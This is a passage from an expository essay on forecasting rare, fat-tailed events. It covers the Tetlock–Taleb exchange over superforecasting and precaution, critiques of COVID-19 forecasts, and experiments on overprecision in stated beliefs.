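Tetlock and colleagues argue that the two programmes complement each other. Good forecasters are better at telling real threats from false alarms, and someone else then decides how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing a real threat. Tetlock and colleagues roughly estimate that decision-makers who want to catch half of all real threats must accept false alarms in 16 per cent of harmless cases if they rely on superforecasters, and in 31 per cent if they rely on ordinary forecasters. To catch 99 per cent of threats, they must accept false alarms in 90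 and 96 per cent of harmless cases respectively.

By the same figures, this skill may help less with disasters, because a cautious government wants to be near the 99 per cent end, where better forecasters remove few false alarms. Rarer threats also mean more false alarms for each true one. If only one case in 1,000 is a real threat, superforecasters would raise about 320 false alarms for every true one even at the 50 per cent setting, and ordinary forecasters about 620. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the benefit of their methods probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody had yet tested how far it extends.

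Tetlock and colleagues in turn press Taleb on how he tells a serious systemic risk from a frivolous one. Taleb and his co-authors restrict their precautionary rule to multiplicative risks that threaten a whole system, but somebody still has to judge whether a given story about, say, the Large Hadron Collider is plausible enough to count. Tetlock and colleagues think this is an unstated probability judgement. It cannot be made from α or extreme value theory, because a belief about sizes applies only once the forecaster accepts that the process could occur.

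In their 2023 reply, Taleb and his co-authors do not answer this point. They deny that the 2013 paper treated the two approaches as complementary and say it argued the opposite for fat-tailed quantities. The abstract supports Taleb on hedging but does not address whether better yes-or-no forecasts help people prepare.

They also give a new result about errors in probabilities. Suppose the forecaster's uncertainty about a probability follows a Beta distribution, from a flexible family of distributions for numbers between 0 and 1. The event size that has that probability of being exceeded then has a power-law tail, even if the error in the probability is small. Its tail index is a × α, where the Beta parameter a determines how much weight the belief puts near zero.

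Whether this matters depends on a. For a forecast of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a is about 24, so with α = 1.15 the size has a tail index of about 27 and its variance is finite. If the standard deviation is nearly 5 points, as large as the forecast, a is 1 and the variance is infinite. The result matters for rare events, where errors are often as large as the probability. It does not apply to a typical tournament question, which fixes the threshold in advance.

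The expected amount equals the probability of crossing a threshold multiplied by the average size of the outcomes above it, so Taleb and his co-authors go too far when they conclude that skill at predicting the probability gives "no information" about the expected amount. Tetlock and colleagues ask what an American president should have done in late 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic from 1 to 10 per cent. If the shape of the tail had stayed the same, the expected toll would also have risen tenfold, whatever α was. Taleb's side asks who would act differently if the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea went from 15 to 17 per cent. That change raises the expected toll by only 13 per cent, far less than the uncertainty about the size of the toll.

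Forecasters could also convey something about size by answering yes-or-no questions at several thresholds. In the example with a minimum of 1, the chance of exceeding 1,000 is 0.035 per cent at α = 1.15 and 0.071 per cent at α = 1.05, and α can be calculated exactly from the ratio between the chances of exceeding 100 and 1,000. But a few hundred outcomes are too few to check such small probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues accept that assessing a war between China and the United States would require whole distributions and a different score, such as the logarithmic score.

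### The COVID-19 forecasts

The journal exchange over superforecasting grew out of a 2020 debate about whether forecasting of the pandemic had failed. Ioannidis and colleagues argued that it had and listed examples.

| Forecast | Predicted | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in Georgia within a month of reopening | over 23,000 | 896 |
| Hospital beds needed in New York | up to 140,000 | 18,569 patients in hospital on 10 April |
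| Hospital beds needed in Tennessee | 15,500 | 1,232, in a revised forecast days later |
| British deaths from swine flu in 2009 | 3,100 to 65,000 | 457 |

They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, groupthink and a tendency to publicise extreme forecasts. They also listed a cause they consider impossible to fix, which is that small errors in a growth rate become large errors in the result. Uncertain growth produces a power law in the same way. If deaths in Georgia had grown exponentially from a common starting point, overstating the daily growth rate by about 11 percentage points for 30 days would account for the whole error.

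Some of the examples are more damaging than others. The swine flu range missed the true figure, but 140,000 beds was an upper limit. Gelman (2020), in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, points out that upper limits are by nature usually too high, and that a journalist had recently mistaken the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson's upper limits for predictions. Ioannidis and colleagues also cite a forecast of between 50 and 150,000 British deaths from foot-and-mouth disease, but the study they reference is about BSE in sheep, and its lower limit was close to what happened.

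Forecasts also change what people do. If a warning leads people to stay at home, a lower toll does not show that the warning was wrong. Taleb and colleagues make this point about the June 2020 warning by Anthony Fauci, the American infectious disease official, that daily cases could reach 100,000. They regard his warning as a signal about the consequences of doing nothing.

They reject the forecasts on Ioannidis's list for a different reason. They think both the forecasters and their critics were wrong, and that the forecasters would have been wrong even if their numbers had come true, because a single number describes a fat-tailed process badly. But they overstate how common single-number forecasts were. Ioannidis and colleagues themselves reproduce eight models' predictions of American deaths in one week of the summer of 2020. The central figures ranged from 2,419 to 11,190, and the 95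 per cent intervals together ran from fewer than 100 to more than 16,000.

Gelman agreed with Taleb in opposing point forecasts. He found distributional forecasts hard to make but thought people should still try, using every resource they have. He also criticized Ioannidis for leaving his own forecast off the list. In April 2020 Ioannidis had estimated that COVID-19 would cause fewer than 40,000 American deaths that season, but the total had passed 100,000 before the June article appeared.

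Taleb and colleagues replied that the problem is worse than Gelman thinks, because a distribution built from past observations leaves out the tail. They would instead estimate α and plan for extremes. That advice suits the decision whether to close borders in the first weeks of an outbreak, but it doesn't help a hospital decide how many beds to staff next week, since α describes how epidemics vary in size and not the current state of any one epidemic. The two sides disagree less about the first weeks than their language suggests, because Ioannidis and colleagues also consider immediate precaution legitimate until good evidence arrives.

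*Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* later compared short-term forecasts from the models that the CDC listed, and found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases from 24 teams. Combinations of several models did best. But while cases were growing in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the forecasters' 95 per cent intervals contained the true figure less than half the time. Gelman's judgement about distributional forecasts therefore holds even a few weeks ahead.

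### What people state as their beliefs

Psychologists find the same fault in individuals, whose stated ranges are too narrow, and call it overprecision. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, proposed showing people every possible outcome, divided into bands, and asking for the probability of each. The 90 per cent intervals implied by these answers were wider than those people stated directly and contained the truth more often.

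Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the task itself widened the intervals, because people may feel obliged to put some probability in bands they think impossible. In ten preregistered experiments, people predicted American football results or other respondents' preferences. Some then filled in a belief distribution, and everyone rated their confidence in their prediction in the same way.

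In one experiment, 583 football fans predicted how many points a team would score. Their predictions were within five points of the result 38 per cent of the time, though on average they put the chance at 61 per cent. Those who had filled in a distribution put it about four percentage points higher than those who had not. The increase was similar in an experiment with 1,816 people, whether they filled in the distribution before or after making their prediction. The method usually raised confidence, though some experiments showed no effect. In most of the experiments that compared intervals, Hu and Simmons also reproduced the wider intervals that Haran and colleagues had found, so a wider stated range need not mean that a person feels less sure.

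Professionals are overconfident too. In 2025 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman published an analysis of more than 60,000 judgements by national security officials. The officials' stated probabilities were closer to certainty than their accuracy justified.

These experiments show that people's beliefs are too narrow, but not that those beliefs have, or should have, infinite variance. Suppose someone's 90 per cent intervals contain the truth only half the time and the errors are normal. Making the intervals about 2.4 times as wide fixes this, and the corrected belief is still normal, so all its moments are finite.

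The experiments could not have detected an infinite variance. Percentages of respondents cannot exceed 100, so beliefs about them have finite variance. The football question had an open top band, "43 points or more", but Hu and Simmons had to close it at 48 to calculate the intervals. Someone who puts 2 per cent in an open top band could hold a belief with any α, because the answer does not show how that 2 per cent is spread over larger values. A 90 per cent interval does not identify the tail either. The worked example has infinite variance and a 90 per cent interval from 1,035 to 7,368. A lognormal with a median of about 2,760 and σ of about 0.6 has the same interval, but its variance is finite.
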